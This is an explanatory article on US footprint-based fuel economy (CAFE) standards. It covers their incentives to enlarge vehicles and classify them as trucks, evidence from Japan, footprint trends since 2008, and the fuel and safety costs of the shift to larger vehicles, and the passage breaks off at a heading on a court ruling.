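Since model year 2011, a vehicle's fuel economy target has depended on its size as well as its category, with easier targets for larger vehicles. New vehicles have grown by about 5 per cent since 2008. Roughly two-thirds of that increase came from growth within vehicle types, and the rest came from buyers moving from sedans to larger types. The targets gave manufacturers an incentive to build larger vehicles, but the best evidence that manufacturers respond to such incentives comes from Japan.

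### Why NHTSA gave up the flat standard

Before model year 2011, every company's cars faced the same fuel economy standard, regardless of size. A small, light car burns less fuel than a large one with the same technology, so a company could raise its average without improving its engines by shrinking its cars or selling more small ones. NHTSA now blames the early standards for cuts in size and weight that put people in smaller vehicles at greater risk in a crash. The flat standard was also much harder on Ford, General Motors and Chrysler than on Toyota and Honda, which sold mostly small cars.

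In 2006, NHTSA issued size-based targets for light trucks, starting in model year 2008. Manufacturers could at first choose to meet a flat standard instead (Jean 2015, *Do Footprint-based CAFE Standards Make Car Models Bigger?*). The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 then required the standards for both cars and light trucks to be a mathematical function of at least one vehicle attribute related to fuel economy. Congress did not specify the attribute, and NHTSA chose footprint. In March 2009, it set footprint targets for both fleets for model year 2011.

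A vehicle's footprint is the area of the rectangle between the points where its tyres meet the road, calculated by multiplying its wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) by its track width (the distance between the left and right tyres). Height and overhanging bumpers don't count, so a crossover can have the same footprint as the sedan it is based on.

### The target curve

The formula that turns a footprint into a fuel economy target is called the target curve. Since model year 2012 it has been

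TARGET = 1 / MIN[MAX(c × footprint + d, 1/a), 1/b]

The formula works in gallons per mile and converts the result to mpg. In the expression c × footprint + d, c is the extra fuel per mile that the rule allows for each square foot, and d is a fixed amount added for every vehicle. The parameters a and b are the highest and lowest targets, in mpg, that any vehicle can face, which keeps targets from being impossible for very small vehicles or too easy for very large ones. NHTSA published these coefficients for model year 2012 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

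| Parameter | Passenger cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| a (highest target, mpg) | 35.95 | 29.82 |
| b (lowest target, mpg) | 27.95 | 22.27 |
| c (gallons per mile per square foot) | 0.0005308 | 0.0004546 |
| d (gallons per mile) | 0.006057 | 0.014900 |

For a car with a footprint of 45 square feet, the line gives 0.0005308 × 45 + 0.006057, or 0.02994 gallons per mile. That is between 1/a (0.02782) and 1/b (0.03578), so neither limit applies and the target is 1 ÷ 0.02994, or 33.4 mpg. For a car of 55 square feet, the line gives 0.03525 gallons per mile, or a target of 28.4 mpg.

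If the 45-square-foot vehicle is a light truck, the light-truck column applies. The line gives 0.0004546 × 45 + 0.0149 = 0.03536 gallons per mile, or a target of 28.3 mpg.

| Footprint (square feet) | Car target (mpg) | Light-truck target (mpg) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.0 | 29.8 |
| 45 | 33.4 | 28.3 |
| 50 | 30.7 | 26.6 |
| 55 | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| 60 | 28.0 | 23.7 |
| 70 | 28.0 | 22.3 |

The car curve slopes between 41 and 56 square feet and is flat on either side. The truck curve keeps sloping until 66 square feet.

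A manufacturer's required average is the harmonic mean of the targets for all the vehicles in its fleet, so it depends on what the company sells. NHTSA explained in its 2022 rule that the curves are the actual standards and the fleet averages it announces are projections.

Suppose a company sells equal numbers of the 45-square-foot and 55-square-foot cars, so it must average 30.7 mpg. If the larger car rises to three-quarters of sales, the requirement falls to 29.5 mpg, and a company whose cars all met their targets before the shift still complies. Under a flat standard, the same shift would have put it out of compliance. Footprint targets therefore removed most of CAFE's pressure on the sales mix within each category.

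### A longer wheelbase or a truck label

A manufacturer can still get an easier target for a particular vehicle by enlarging its footprint or by qualifying it as a truck. On a car with a 62-inch track, 2.3 inches of extra wheelbase adds a square foot of footprint. For the 45-square-foot car above, that lowers the target from 33.4 to 32.8 mpg. The change makes compliance easier if it reduces the car's fuel economy by less than 0.6 mpg.

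Size-based targets would probably often give companies a reason to make vehicles larger. According to *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014), regulators set the slope of the curve relating fuel economy targets to footprint by fitting a line to the vehicles already on sale. Vehicles with a larger footprint usually also had more weight and a bigger engine, so the slope allows for all three. A company that lengthens the wheelbase without enlarging the engine may use only part of the allowance and keep the rest.

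*Automobile technology and tradeoffs*, a study of the models sold in the United States from 2005 to 2014, supports the same conclusion. With other attributes held equal, vehicles with larger footprints had better fuel economy. This does not prove that a car can be lengthened without using more fuel, since a longer car normally weighs more, and the study measured footprint as overall width times length. But it suggests that size by itself increases fuel use less than the curve assumes.

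Classifying a vehicle with a 45-square-foot footprint as a truck instead of a car lowers its target from 33.4 to 28.3 mpg. Enlarging a car by ten square feet would lower its target by about as much, but would take nearly two feet of extra wheelbase. Over 150,000 miles, the truck classification allows the vehicle about 810 more gallons of fuel. Under the flat standards of 1996 to 2004, it allowed 1,790 more gallons, partly because the gap between the car and truck standards included an allowance for size. The footprint curves therefore cut this extra fuel allowance by more than half for a small crossover.

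The dollar value of these incentives depends on the price of compliance credits. *How much do regulations for fuel economy and emissions incentivize the production of larger vehicles*, a 2023 analysis by the economics research institute Resources for the Future, used estimated credit values and the 2022 rules. It found that enlarging a vehicle's footprint from 45 to 55 square feet, with no change in fuel economy, earned about $2,700 in credits, and converting a car to a light truck earned about $3,100.

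Ten years earlier, the same growth was worth far less. On the MY 2012 car curve, ten more square feet of footprint allowed about 800 more gallons of fuel over 150,000 miles, worth $250 to $290 at the credit prices that Davis and Knittel used. The two figures come from different methods, but the standards also became much stricter over that decade. The reward for size was therefore probably small when footprint targets began and substantial by the early 2020s.

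### A simulation of the 2014 market

Before there was much experience with footprint targets, *Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) simulated how companies would respond to them. In its model of 473 vehicles, companies could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, trade acceleration for fuel economy and change prices, and each company responded to its competitors' choices. The 21 scenarios used different assumptions about how much buyers value size and acceleration.

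Average vehicle size, weighted by sales, rose in 20 of the 21 scenarios. The increase ranged from 2 to 32 per cent, or 1 to 16 square feet, according to Science & Enterprise. It lowered average fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg and raised the vehicles' carbon dioxide emissions by 5 to 15 per cent. The incentive to enlarge vehicles was stronger for light trucks than for cars. The exception was a scenario in which buyers cared little about size and a great deal about acceleration. A larger body is heavier and slower, so enlarging cars would have lost too many sales.

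The range is wide because the answer depends on buyers' preferences, which economists can estimate only roughly. Its upper end is not believable as a forecast, because sixteen more square feet would have brought the average new vehicle to about 65, well above the 60.2 that General Motors' light trucks averaged in MY 2024. The model also let companies choose new dimensions freely, although they had settled the designs of many MY 2014 vehicles years before. Size rose under almost every assumption, however, and this result is more useful because it shows that the targets did reward larger vehicles when a company was able to redesign them.

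### Japan's weight steps

Japan has had weight-based fuel economy standards for decades, and its targets fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the schedule for cars sold from 2001 to 2008, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre (about 31 mpg). At 1,520 kilograms, the target dropped to 10.5 (about 25 mpg). A manufacturer with a 1,510-kilogram car could therefore lower the car's target by about 6 mpg by adding 10 kilograms.

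Ito and Sallee (2018) looked for bunching at the thresholds in this schedule, as Sallee and Slemrod had done with the gas guzzler tax. According to their 2014 working paper, they used government data on every new model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year, and counted the models in each 10-kilogram weight band. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the thresholds, to estimate how many models there would have been at each weight without the thresholds.

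At 1,520 kilograms there were 3.75 times as many models as the curve implied, or 285 extra models. Models also clustered at nearly all the other thresholds. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of models heavier in response to the rule, by 110 kilograms on average, or roughly a tenth of the car's weight. They assumed that no car had moved up more than one step, so the true increase may be larger. They counted models, not sales, so the share of cars on the road that gained weight may differ.

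In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps, and the clumps in vehicle weight moved to the new thresholds. It is hard to think of anything except the rule that would have moved them. Engineers designing to a few standard weights could have produced clumps at round numbers, but that would not explain the move. The government also began to pay buyers about $1,000 for each car that beat its new target, so the subsidy may have contributed to the later clumps, but it cannot explain the earlier ones.

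### Why the American curve leaves fewer traces

Under a stepped schedule, extra weight doesn't ease a car's fuel economy target until the car reaches the next threshold. Cars that manufacturers made heavier because of the rule therefore cluster at the thresholds, and the cars in between indicate what the distribution of weights would be without the rule.

Where the fuel economy target slopes smoothly with footprint, each extra square inch loosens it by the same small amount. If manufacturers respond by making a thousand models one square foot larger, the whole size distribution shifts without forming clumps. The total distortion could be as large as in Japan, but researchers would have no undistorted models for comparison. The American footprint data can therefore look ordinary whether or not the rule has made vehicles larger.

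Popular accounts often miss this difference. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High 2018) describes the American rule as sorting vehicles into bins, but each footprint on the slope has its own target. *Fuel standards are supersizing our vehicles*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, applies the Japanese result to the United States and calls the difference between weight and footprint minor. That difference matters more than the article suggests, because a company can add weight to a car at almost any time with heavier parts or more equipment, but it usually has to wait for a redesign to move the axles. Manufacturers therefore probably responded more slowly in the United States than in Japan, and perhaps less.

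Jean used the flat ends of the American curve to test its effect on vehicle size. The model year 2011 curve was S-shaped, steep between 40 and 50 square feet and nearly flat outside that range. A mid-sized model could therefore get a much easier target by growing, while a very small or very large one would gain almost nothing. Jean compared how models of 41 to 49 square feet changed between model year 2009 and model years 2011 and 2012 with how models below 39 or above 51 square feet changed. Jean found some statistically significant evidence of growth, but only when assuming that the effect was larger for models with a larger market share.

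This is weak support. Manufacturers began building MY 2011 vehicles little more than a year after NHTSA announced the targets, and MY 2012 vehicles a year after that, so many models would not have come up for redesign in time. The comparison group is also odd, since tiny cars and large trucks may have been changing for reasons that did not affect mid-sized cars. A longer period would give manufacturers more time to respond, but would make it harder to separate the effect of the targets from other influences on vehicle size.

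### Footprints since 2008

The average new vehicle's footprint grew from 48.9 square feet in MY 2008 to 51.5 in MY 2024, according to EPA (2026). Every type of vehicle grew, but none grew as much as the fleet average.

| Vehicle type | Growth in average footprint, MY 2008–2024 | Share of production, MY 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sedans and wagons | 3.4% | 23.7% |
| SUVs classed as cars | 3.7% | 10.6% |
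| SUVs classed as trucks | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| Minivans and vans | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Pickups | 3.9% | 14.1% |
| All vehicles | 5.4% | 100% |

If the mix of vehicle types had not changed, the average footprint would have grown by about 3.5 per cent, whether the types are weighted by their 2009 or 2024 shares. That growth accounts for about 1.7 square feet of the 2.6-square-foot increase. The other 0.9 came from a shift towards types with larger footprints. Footprint targets could have affected the first part by rewarding larger designs and the second by reducing the pressure to sell small vehicles.

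The growth within types is modest. On a typical car, 1.7 square feet is about four inches of wheelbase. Some of the growth came from manufacturers dropping their smallest models, which raises a type's average without making any vehicle larger. The Honda Fit, a hatchback with a footprint of about 40 square feet, left the American market after model year 2020, and vehicles below 45 square feet have slowly declined in EPA's data.

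The footprint rule may have helped to remove small cars from the market. Under a flat standard of 33 mpg, about what the MY 2012 curve required of cars on average, a small car that got 40 mpg would have earned its maker nearly twice as much credit as it did under the curve. Small cars therefore offset much less of the shortfall from large ones under the curve. Whether the rule made vehicles larger depends on what it is compared with. The flat standard had subsidised small cars, and vehicles would have grown somewhat if Congress had simply repealed it.

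Average sizes for the legal categories can mislead. The Department of Energy's *Average Vehicle Footprint for Cars and Light Trucks* (2011) gives 45.4 square feet for cars and 53.0 for light trucks in model year 2008. By model year 2024 the averages were 47.1 and 53.8. The truck average rose by only 1.5 per cent, even though every type of truck grew by at least 3.3 per cent, because small crossovers made up a larger share of trucks by then. EPA has also changed which vehicles it counts as trucks, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

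The growth in average footprint does not match the timing of the incentive very well. The average was 48.8 square feet in MY 2012 and 49.5 in MY 2016. It then rose to 51.5 in MY 2021, while the truck share went from 44.7 to 62.9 per cent. It was still 51.5 in MY 2024, so vehicles stopped growing at about the time larger footprints were earning the most credit. Manufacturers may have needed longer to respond, but a strong effect should have begun to show by then. Electric vehicles tend to be slightly larger than gasoline vehicles of the same type, but without them and plug-in hybrids the MY 2024 average would have been only 0.1 square feet lower.

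The early figures are also less reliable. Manufacturers have reported footprints to EPA only since MY 2011, and EPA assembled the data for 2008 to 2010 from various sources. EPA originally published an average footprint of 48.8 square feet for MY 2010 but now lists 48.5. The difference is more than a sixth of the estimated growth within vehicle types.

In MY 2014, the year Whitefoot and Skerlos modelled, the average footprint was only 1.6 per cent above its 2008 level, including the change in the mix of vehicles sold. That is near the bottom of the range they simulated. However, their figures compare vehicles under the footprint rule with the same vehicles at unchanged sizes. Gasoline cost well over $3 a gallon for much of that period, so vehicles might have shrunk without the rule, in which case its effect was larger than the observed growth.

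### What buyers pay for size

Resources for the Future also estimated that buyers would pay about $12,000 more for a vehicle of 55 square feet than for one of 45, over four times what the larger vehicle earned in credits. They would pay about $8,900 for all-wheel drive, nearly three times the credit for converting a car to a truck. The institute concludes that the regulatory incentives were smaller than those from demand, but large enough to change how manufacturers approach size and classification.

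Even without any rule, a company would have enlarged its vehicles until adding more size cost as much as buyers would pay for it. The credit can make it profitable to go further, so these ratios don't show how much of the growth in vehicle size the credit caused. If buyers value one more square foot at $1,200 and it costs $1,300 to provide, a company without the credit leaves the vehicle alone, while a company that earns $270 for the extra size enlarges it. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the cost rises as vehicles get larger, which nobody outside the companies knows well.

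The value of $270 per square foot also applies only if the larger vehicle gets the same fuel economy. If it burns half of the extra fuel that the curve allows, the reward is halved, and 1.7 square feet would have been worth about $230 per vehicle in 2022. Manufacturers adjusted designs to save slightly more than that under the gas guzzler tax, but improving fuel economy by a tenth of a mile per gallon is much easier than adding four inches of wheelbase. The credits may well have led manufacturers to enlarge some models that were due for redesign anyway, but they are unlikely to have paid for a redesign by themselves.

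### The defence of footprint targets

Defenders of footprint targets can point out that the targets spread fuel-saving improvements more evenly across vehicles. Ito and Sallee compare the Volkswagen Jetta with a larger Honda Accord that has a 3.5-litre engine. Under a flat standard, the Accord would need a big improvement and the Jetta a small one, while under the footprint curve both need about the same improvement. Each additional improvement to a car tends to cost more than the last, so saving the same amount of fuel is cheaper if both cars improve a little than if the Accord improves a lot. The curve also removes the flat standard's incentive to shrink vehicles, which had raised safety complaints.

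Footprint-based targets reward weight reduction more fully than the weight-based targets that Europe, Japan and China used. A company that replaces steel with aluminium gets a harder target under a weight-based rule, which cancels some of the benefit, but it keeps all of the benefit under a footprint rule, as Resources for the Future's *Research questions for the midterm CAFE review* explains. American pickups fit this argument. Their average footprint has grown since 2008, but they weigh less than they did in model year 2014, partly because some now have aluminium bodies.

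The strongest reply is that credit trading can even out costs without rewarding size. If Honda finds the Accord expensive to improve, it can improve another model or buy credits from a company with cheaper options. Ito and Sallee show that when all companies can trade freely, the best slope for the curve is zero, because the slope then only distorts vehicle size. In their simulation of the Japanese market, weight-based targets did better than a flat standard without trading but worse than a flat standard with trading.

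CAFE has allowed trading between companies since 2011, so on this argument the footprint slope has had little economic purpose. NHTSA proposed in December 2025 to abolish this trading, and by Ito and Sallee's reasoning, ending it would justify some allowance for size. That allowance would still be smaller than the one NHTSA gets by fitting a line to existing vehicles, because NHTSA's method treats vehicle size as something manufacturers cannot change.

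A flat standard would still reward small cars even with trading, so trading does not remove the safety objection to it. But larger vehicles protect their occupants partly at the expense of people outside them, so it is not obvious that a rule should encourage size to improve safety.

Critics have also suspected that regulators chose footprint to help Detroit. *Bad policy ideas that refuse to die*, from the vehicle-emissions research group ICCT, rejects this as a myth that German and Chinese manufacturers had repeated to argue for weight-based rules. According to *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (2011), Skerlos thought the size adjustment was partly a response to concerns about safety and the effect on domestic carmakers. The curve did favour companies with large vehicles by giving them lower mpg targets. On the model year 2012 truck curve, a fleet with the average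 footprint of General Motors' model year 2024 trucks would need about 23.7 mpg, compared with about 27.9 mpg for a fleet with the average footprint of Subaru's.

Congress required the standards to depend on a vehicle attribute but did not say how strongly. NHTSA could halve the slope of the curves (c) and raise the intercept (d) to keep the average requirement the same. Each extra square foot would then loosen a vehicle's target by half as much, and the standard would be somewhat harder to meet for companies that sell large vehicles. The gap between the car and truck curves would remain, and for a small crossover it loosens the target as much as ten extra square feet do now.

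For now, manufacturers gain very little from a larger footprint, because the CAFE penalty is zero and EPA has repealed its greenhouse gas standards, which also depended on footprint. Vehicles designed since these changes could show whether footprints keep growing without this incentive, though companies may expect a later government to restore it. Researchers will also have less data, because EPA has removed the compliance information from its annual report, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *EPA Report* (2026).

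## What did the shift cost in fuel and lives?

The average new vehicle of model year 2024 got 27.2 mpg, the highest figure on record and more than twice the 13.1 mpg of 1975. It would have gotten about 30.4 mpg if Americans had kept buying the 1975 mix of sedans, vans, pickups and SUVs. The shift's effect on traffic deaths is harder to estimate. Economists broadly agree that heavy, tall vehicles endanger other people on the road, but they disagree about whether the fuel economy standards as a whole have increased or reduced deaths.

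### Fuel

EPA publishes the average fuel economy of each vehicle type, so improvements in the vehicles can be separated from changes in the mix of types. The figures below are real-world estimates in mpg, not CAFE figures. The last two rows are calculated from EPA's data.

| | 1975 | 1985 | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedans and wagons | 13.5 | 23.0 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| SUVs classed as cars | 11.1 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 39.2 |
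| SUVs classed as trucks | 11.0 | 16.5 | 16.7 | 25.7 |
| Minivans and vans | 11.1 | 16.5 | 19.3 | 26.1 |
| Pickups | 11.9 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
| All vehicles, actual mix | 13.1 | 21.3 | 19.9 | 27.2 |
| All vehicles, 1975 mix | 13.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 30.4 |
| Extra fuel per mile from the change in mix | 0% | 2% | 9% | 12% |

The 1975-mix row combines each vehicle type's fuel economy in a given year with its share of production in 1975. For 2024, this gives 0.806/33.5 + 0.001/39.2 + 0.017/25.7 + 0.045/26.1 + 0.131/20.5, or 0.0329 gallons per mile. The actual 2024 fleet averaged 0.0368, a difference of about 590 gallons per vehicle over 150,000 miles.

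Fuel use per mile fell by 52 per cent between 1975 and 2024. With the 1975 mix of vehicle types it would have fallen by 57 per cent, so the shift to larger types cancelled about 9 per cent of the possible saving. The shift also lowered fuel economy when electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids are excluded, since the remaining vehicles averaged 25.6 mpg in 2024 and would have averaged about 29.1 mpg with the 1975 mix.

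Average fuel economy fell by 1.4 mpg between 1985 and 2005, and it would not have fallen if the mix of cars and light trucks had stayed the same. Engines improved throughout the period, but manufacturers used the improvement to move heavier vehicles faster. Average horsepower rose from 114 to 209, weight rose by nearly 800 pounds, and the time to reach 60 miles per hour fell from 14.1 seconds to 9.0. Using the improvement this way probably increased fuel use more than the shift from cars to trucks did.

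The gap in fuel use between SUVs and sedans has narrowed. In 1985 the average SUV classed as a truck burned 1.7 gallons more per 100 miles than the average sedan. By 2024 the difference was 0.9 gallons, probably in large part because crossovers had replaced SUVs built on pickup frames.

### The weight of the other vehicle

If two 3,000-pound cars meet head-on at 30 miles per hour, both stop, so each changes speed by 30 miles per hour. If one weighs 4,000 pounds instead, it pushes the other backwards. The lighter car then changes speed by about 34 miles per hour and the heavier one by about 26. Injury severity rises roughly with the fourth power of this change, so the risk rises by about 70 per cent in the lighter car and falls by about 46 per cent in the heavier one. The combined risk therefore goes up.

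*Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) estimated how vehicle weight affects deaths, using 4.8 million police-reported collisions in eight states, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*. For a vehicle of a given weight, a collision with a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent, which would take it from about 1.9 deaths per thousand collisions to about 2.8. The working paper (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) suggested that the risk was higher still if the striking vehicle was a light truck, so weight is not the only thing that makes trucks dangerous to others.

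In 1975 the average pickup and the average sedan weighed about the same, but by 2024 the pickup was about 1,700 pounds heavier. If the 2014 estimate holds for a difference that large, a collision with the average pickup is roughly 70 to 100 per cent more likely to kill someone in a car than a collision with the average sedan.

Extra weight in a vehicle protects the people inside about as much as it harms the people outside. Two economists writing in ACCESS, a transport research magazine, call added weight a "zero sum game" for safety.

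### Two standards or one

Separate standards for cars and trucks probably widen the weight differences between vehicles, since they push manufacturers towards smaller cars without pushing buyers out of trucks. *Fuel Economy and Safety* (Jacobsen, 2013) estimated how many deaths would result from tightening the separate standards by 1 mpg, and how many would result from getting the same improvement with a single standard for all vehicles.

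Jacobsen first had to separate the risk that comes from a vehicle's design from the risk that comes from how and where people drive it. Large pickups and minivans got almost the same head-injury scores in government crash tests, but large pickups had 18.2 fatal single-vehicle crashes per billion miles and minivans had 4.9. Differences between the vehicles are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Pickup owners drive more on rural roads, where crashes are deadlier, and some of them take more risks. After adjusting for the vehicles, Jacobsen found that pickup drivers were nearly four times as likely as minivan drivers to be in a fatal crash.

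He then simulated which vehicles people would buy under each rule, assuming that drivers would be as risky in their new vehicles as in their old ones. In the simulation, tightening the separate standards led to 149 more deaths a year, while the single standard led to 8 more, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both rules moved people into smaller vehicles, which protect them less in a crash with a tree or a wall. But the single standard also moved people out of trucks and into cars, and the benefit to everyone else roughly offset the harm.

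Jacobsen valued the 149 deaths at about $1 billion a year, or 33 cents for each gallon of gasoline saved. They equal around half a per cent of traffic deaths, but the estimate assumes that only a tenth of the 1 mpg would come from changes in what people buy. If half of it did, the effects would be five times as large. The treatment of drivers matters even more, because the tighter separate standards appeared to save 135 lives when Jacobsen ignored differences between drivers. When he assumed that people drive more carefully in smaller vehicles, the standards still increased deaths, but by less.

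### Did the standards save lives?

Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017) concluded in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion* that CAFE had reduced deaths. They were answering Crandall and Graham's 1989 argument that the standards killed 2,000 to 3,000 people a year by making cars lighter.

Based on the specifications of vehicles sold between 1954 and 2005, each 1 mpg increase in the standard took about 32 pounds off the average car made by an American company. Cars that were already light lost the most, up to about 52 pounds, so weights became more spread out. Japanese manufacturers made their light cars heavier, apparently moving into the gap Detroit had left.

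The economists then used 17 million crashes from 13 states to estimate how deaths depend on the average weight of the vehicles in a crash and on the difference between them. A bigger difference increased deaths, while a lower average reduced them, partly because a lighter vehicle brings less energy into a crash with a fixed object. When they removed CAFE from the model, annual deaths rose by 171 to 439, depending on which vehicles and how much of the country they included.

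The explanation for the lives saved also depends on which vehicles are included. Counting only American companies' vehicles, most of the saved lives in the 13 states came from lower weight in single-vehicle crashes. With foreign vehicles included, the heavier Japanese cars largely offset the fall in average weight, and the lives saved came mainly from smaller weight differences between vehicles. The total for the 13 states was 171 in both cases, but the change in explanation is a reason to treat the result with some caution.

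The two studies make nearly opposite assumptions. Jacobsen assumes vehicles stay the same and people switch between classes, while Bento and colleagues assume people stay in the same class and vehicles change weight. Bento and colleagues also compare the programme with having no programme, whereas Jacobsen examines what happens if the existing rules become stricter. Both could be right, because standards that made most vehicles lighter could have saved lives, and a single standard could have saved more.

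Jacobsen's study is more useful for judging the harm from treating trucks separately, because the other simulation does not include people switching from sedans to SUVs, which the separate rules encouraged.

### Pedestrians and tall front ends

Neither study measures the effect on pedestrians. Bento and colleagues left pedestrian crashes out, and Jacobsen assumed that the mix of vehicles did not affect them, because cars and light trucks each killed about 2.8 pedestrians and cyclists per billion miles. But Greene and Keller, dissenting from the review of CAFE that Congress had ordered, pointed out in *A Dissent on Safety Issues* that pedestrian deaths are concentrated in dense cities, where small vehicles predominate. If light trucks meet fewer pedestrians per mile, they can have the same death rate per mile as cars and still be much more dangerous to the people they hit.

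Between 2000 and 2019, deaths among vehicle occupants fell by 21 per cent while pedestrian deaths rose by 30 per cent. Tyndall (2021), in *Pedestrian deaths and large vehicles*, compared metropolitan areas and found that pedestrian deaths rose most where vehicles had grown most. He estimated that 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2018, or only about 60 a year, if the growth in SUVs had been in cars instead. Replacing every light truck, including pickups and vans, would have prevented more than 8,100 deaths, according to Streetsblog's *The Troubling Tie Between Big Cars and Pedestrian Deaths* (2021). Comparing areas has a weakness, because places where SUVs became popular may also have changed in other ways.

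Tyndall's next study, *The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (2024), examined 3,375 individual police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2021, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. He matched the vehicles to a Canadian government database of vehicle dimensions and compared crashes that were similar in speed, speed limit, light, weather, and the age and sex of the people involved.

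A front end 10 centimetres higher raised a struck pedestrian's risk of death by 22 per cent. A low bonnet usually hits an adult's legs, while a high one hits the chest or head and is more likely to push the person under the vehicle. The increase was 21 per cent for adults and 81 per cent for children, although the figure for children comes from only 411 crashes. When Tyndall put height, weight and body type into the same model, only height remained statistically significant.

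Light trucks as a group were 68 per cent deadlier to pedestrians than cars. Compact SUVs were 63 per cent deadlier, pickups 68 per cent and full-size SUVs 99 per cent. Tyndall calculated that replacing all light trucks with cars would save 1,179 pedestrians a year, or 16 per cent of all pedestrian deaths. The estimate falls to 749, or 10 per cent, if the light-truck drivers then drove as fast as car drivers do.

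These totals are probably somewhat high because Tyndall treats the model's estimated increases in odds as increases in probability. If a pedestrian has a 25 per cent chance of dying when hit by a car, 68 per cent higher odds mean a 36 per cent chance when hit by a truck, not 42 per cent. He also had to drop about three-quarters of the crashes because police had not recorded the speed or other details, and the remaining crashes were more often fatal.

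Recent research offers some evidence that vehicle size affects pedestrian deaths, but suggests that it is far from the whole explanation. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* used British casualty records from 2019 to 2022 and found that the odds that a pedestrian's injury was severe or fatal were about 16 per cent higher with large SUVs than with other cars. *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths* compared the United States with 27 other high-income countries. Between 2013 and 2022 the American pedestrian death rate rose while the rate in many of the others fell, and by 2022 it was about three times the median for the other countries. SUVs spread through Europe in the same years, so their popularity alone cannot account for the difference. American SUVs and pickups are larger, but roads, speeds and street lighting also differ.

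### What buyers got

Buyers got the space, towing ability and high seat they wanted, as well as better traction in snow, but they paid more for the vehicle and its fuel. A 2024 SUV classed as a truck burns about 1,350 more gallons than a sedan over 150,000 miles, which at $3 a gallon is about $4,000. Buyers who accept both costs must value the extra space and capability at more than the two combined, so it would be wrong to count the whole fuel bill as a loss to them. The harm to other people comes from the added carbon dioxide and the country's greater need for oil.

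Buyers paid partly for protection from other vehicles. Each family benefits, but Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate implies that other road users lose about as much safety as the family gains. Tyndall found no evidence that the shift to larger vehicles had made motorists safer overall.

The benefit is smallest for buyers who chose a truck only because the rules made it cheaper. Suppose a family would pay $300 more for a sedan than for a crossover, but the truck label makes the crossover $600 cheaper. The family buys the crossover and is $300 better off. The crossover poses the same extra danger to people it might hit as one bought by a family that had always wanted a crossover.

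### Which harms came from the truck label

Large vehicles would cause most of the harm described above however the law classified them. If the rules caused half of the shift to light trucks, which is about the highest estimate economists have offered, the resulting change in the vehicle mix adds about 6 per cent to fuel use per mile.

That calculation leaves out the label's effect on pickups. The average fuel economy of pickups fell 2.4 mpg between 1985 and 2005, although the truck standard rose slightly. Minivans and small crossovers helped make this possible by raising the truck average, which left room for less efficient pickups. Buyers were also moving from compact pickups to full-size ones, so the label does not explain the whole decline.

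The difference between Jacobsen's two estimates is the best measure of how many deaths the light-truck classification causes in crashes between vehicles. That difference is about 140 a year for each 1 mpg by which the government tightens the rules. In his simulation, footprint-based standards caused only 6 additional deaths, because they give buyers little reason to change the size of their vehicles.

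The light-truck label probably matters less for pedestrians. The Ford F-150 and Chevrolet Silverado, whose front ends average 1.39 metres high in Tyndall's data, are pickups and would be trucks under any sensible definition. The front end of the Honda CR-V, which can be a car or a truck depending on its drivetrain, has never been higher than 1.24 metres. Tyndall attributes up to 398 deaths a year to compact SUVs. If half of their buyers would have chosen a sedan under a common standard, the label would account for up to about 200 of those deaths. Half is probably too high.

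The clearance rules may also add slightly to pedestrian deaths. Subaru planned to raise the Outback sedan by an inch and a half (3.8 centimetres). If its front end rose by the same amount, Tyndall's estimate implies that a pedestrian hit by the raised version would be about 8 per cent more likely to die.

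## Why did the definition last almost fifty years, and what changed in 2026?

NHTSA could have changed the definition of a light truck at almost any time, because the statute leaves most of it to the agency. A revision required a public proposal and a comment period, but no new law. Yet most of the 1977 tests remained in force until 2026.

The classification tests became harder to change as SUVs became more common. Moving every SUV into the car category would have affected less than 2% of new vehicles in model year 1980, but half of them by 2024. NHTSA changed the tests in the same rule that lowered the standards for both cars and light trucks, a little over a year after Congress set the penalty for missing those standards to zero.

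### The 2006 truck rule

The George W. Bush administration considered redefining cars and trucks in the early 2000s. It also considered extending the truck standards to vehicles with a GVWR of up to 10,000 pounds, such as the Hummer H2, according to Work Truck, a trade magazine that drew on New York Times reporting. An official involved said regulators were focusing on trucks partly because they could not change the fuel economy rules for cars without explicit permission from Congress.

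That restriction made it awkward to reclassify SUVs as cars. The car standard was a flat 27.5 mpg, and NHTSA could not replace it with one that varied with vehicle size. An SUV that got 20 mpg fell 0.7 mpg short of the truck standard, which cost a company without credits about $40 in penalties. If the same SUV had been classified as a car, it would have fallen 7.5 mpg short, at a cost of about $410.

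In April 2006 NHTSA gave trucks size-based targets and changed which vehicles counted as trucks. It brought passenger SUVs and vans of up to 10,000 pounds into the truck fleet from model year 2011, too late to affect the Excursion or the Hummer. It also phased out the removable-seat test and added the third-row test.

The new seat test ruled out the method Chrysler had used to qualify the PT Cruiser as a truck, but it gave manufacturers another that suited more vehicles. Few buyers want to unbolt a seat and store it in the garage, whereas a seat that folds into the floor is a selling point. Manufacturers could now earn the truck label with equipment that large families wanted anyway, and three-row crossovers have qualified this way ever since.

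### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

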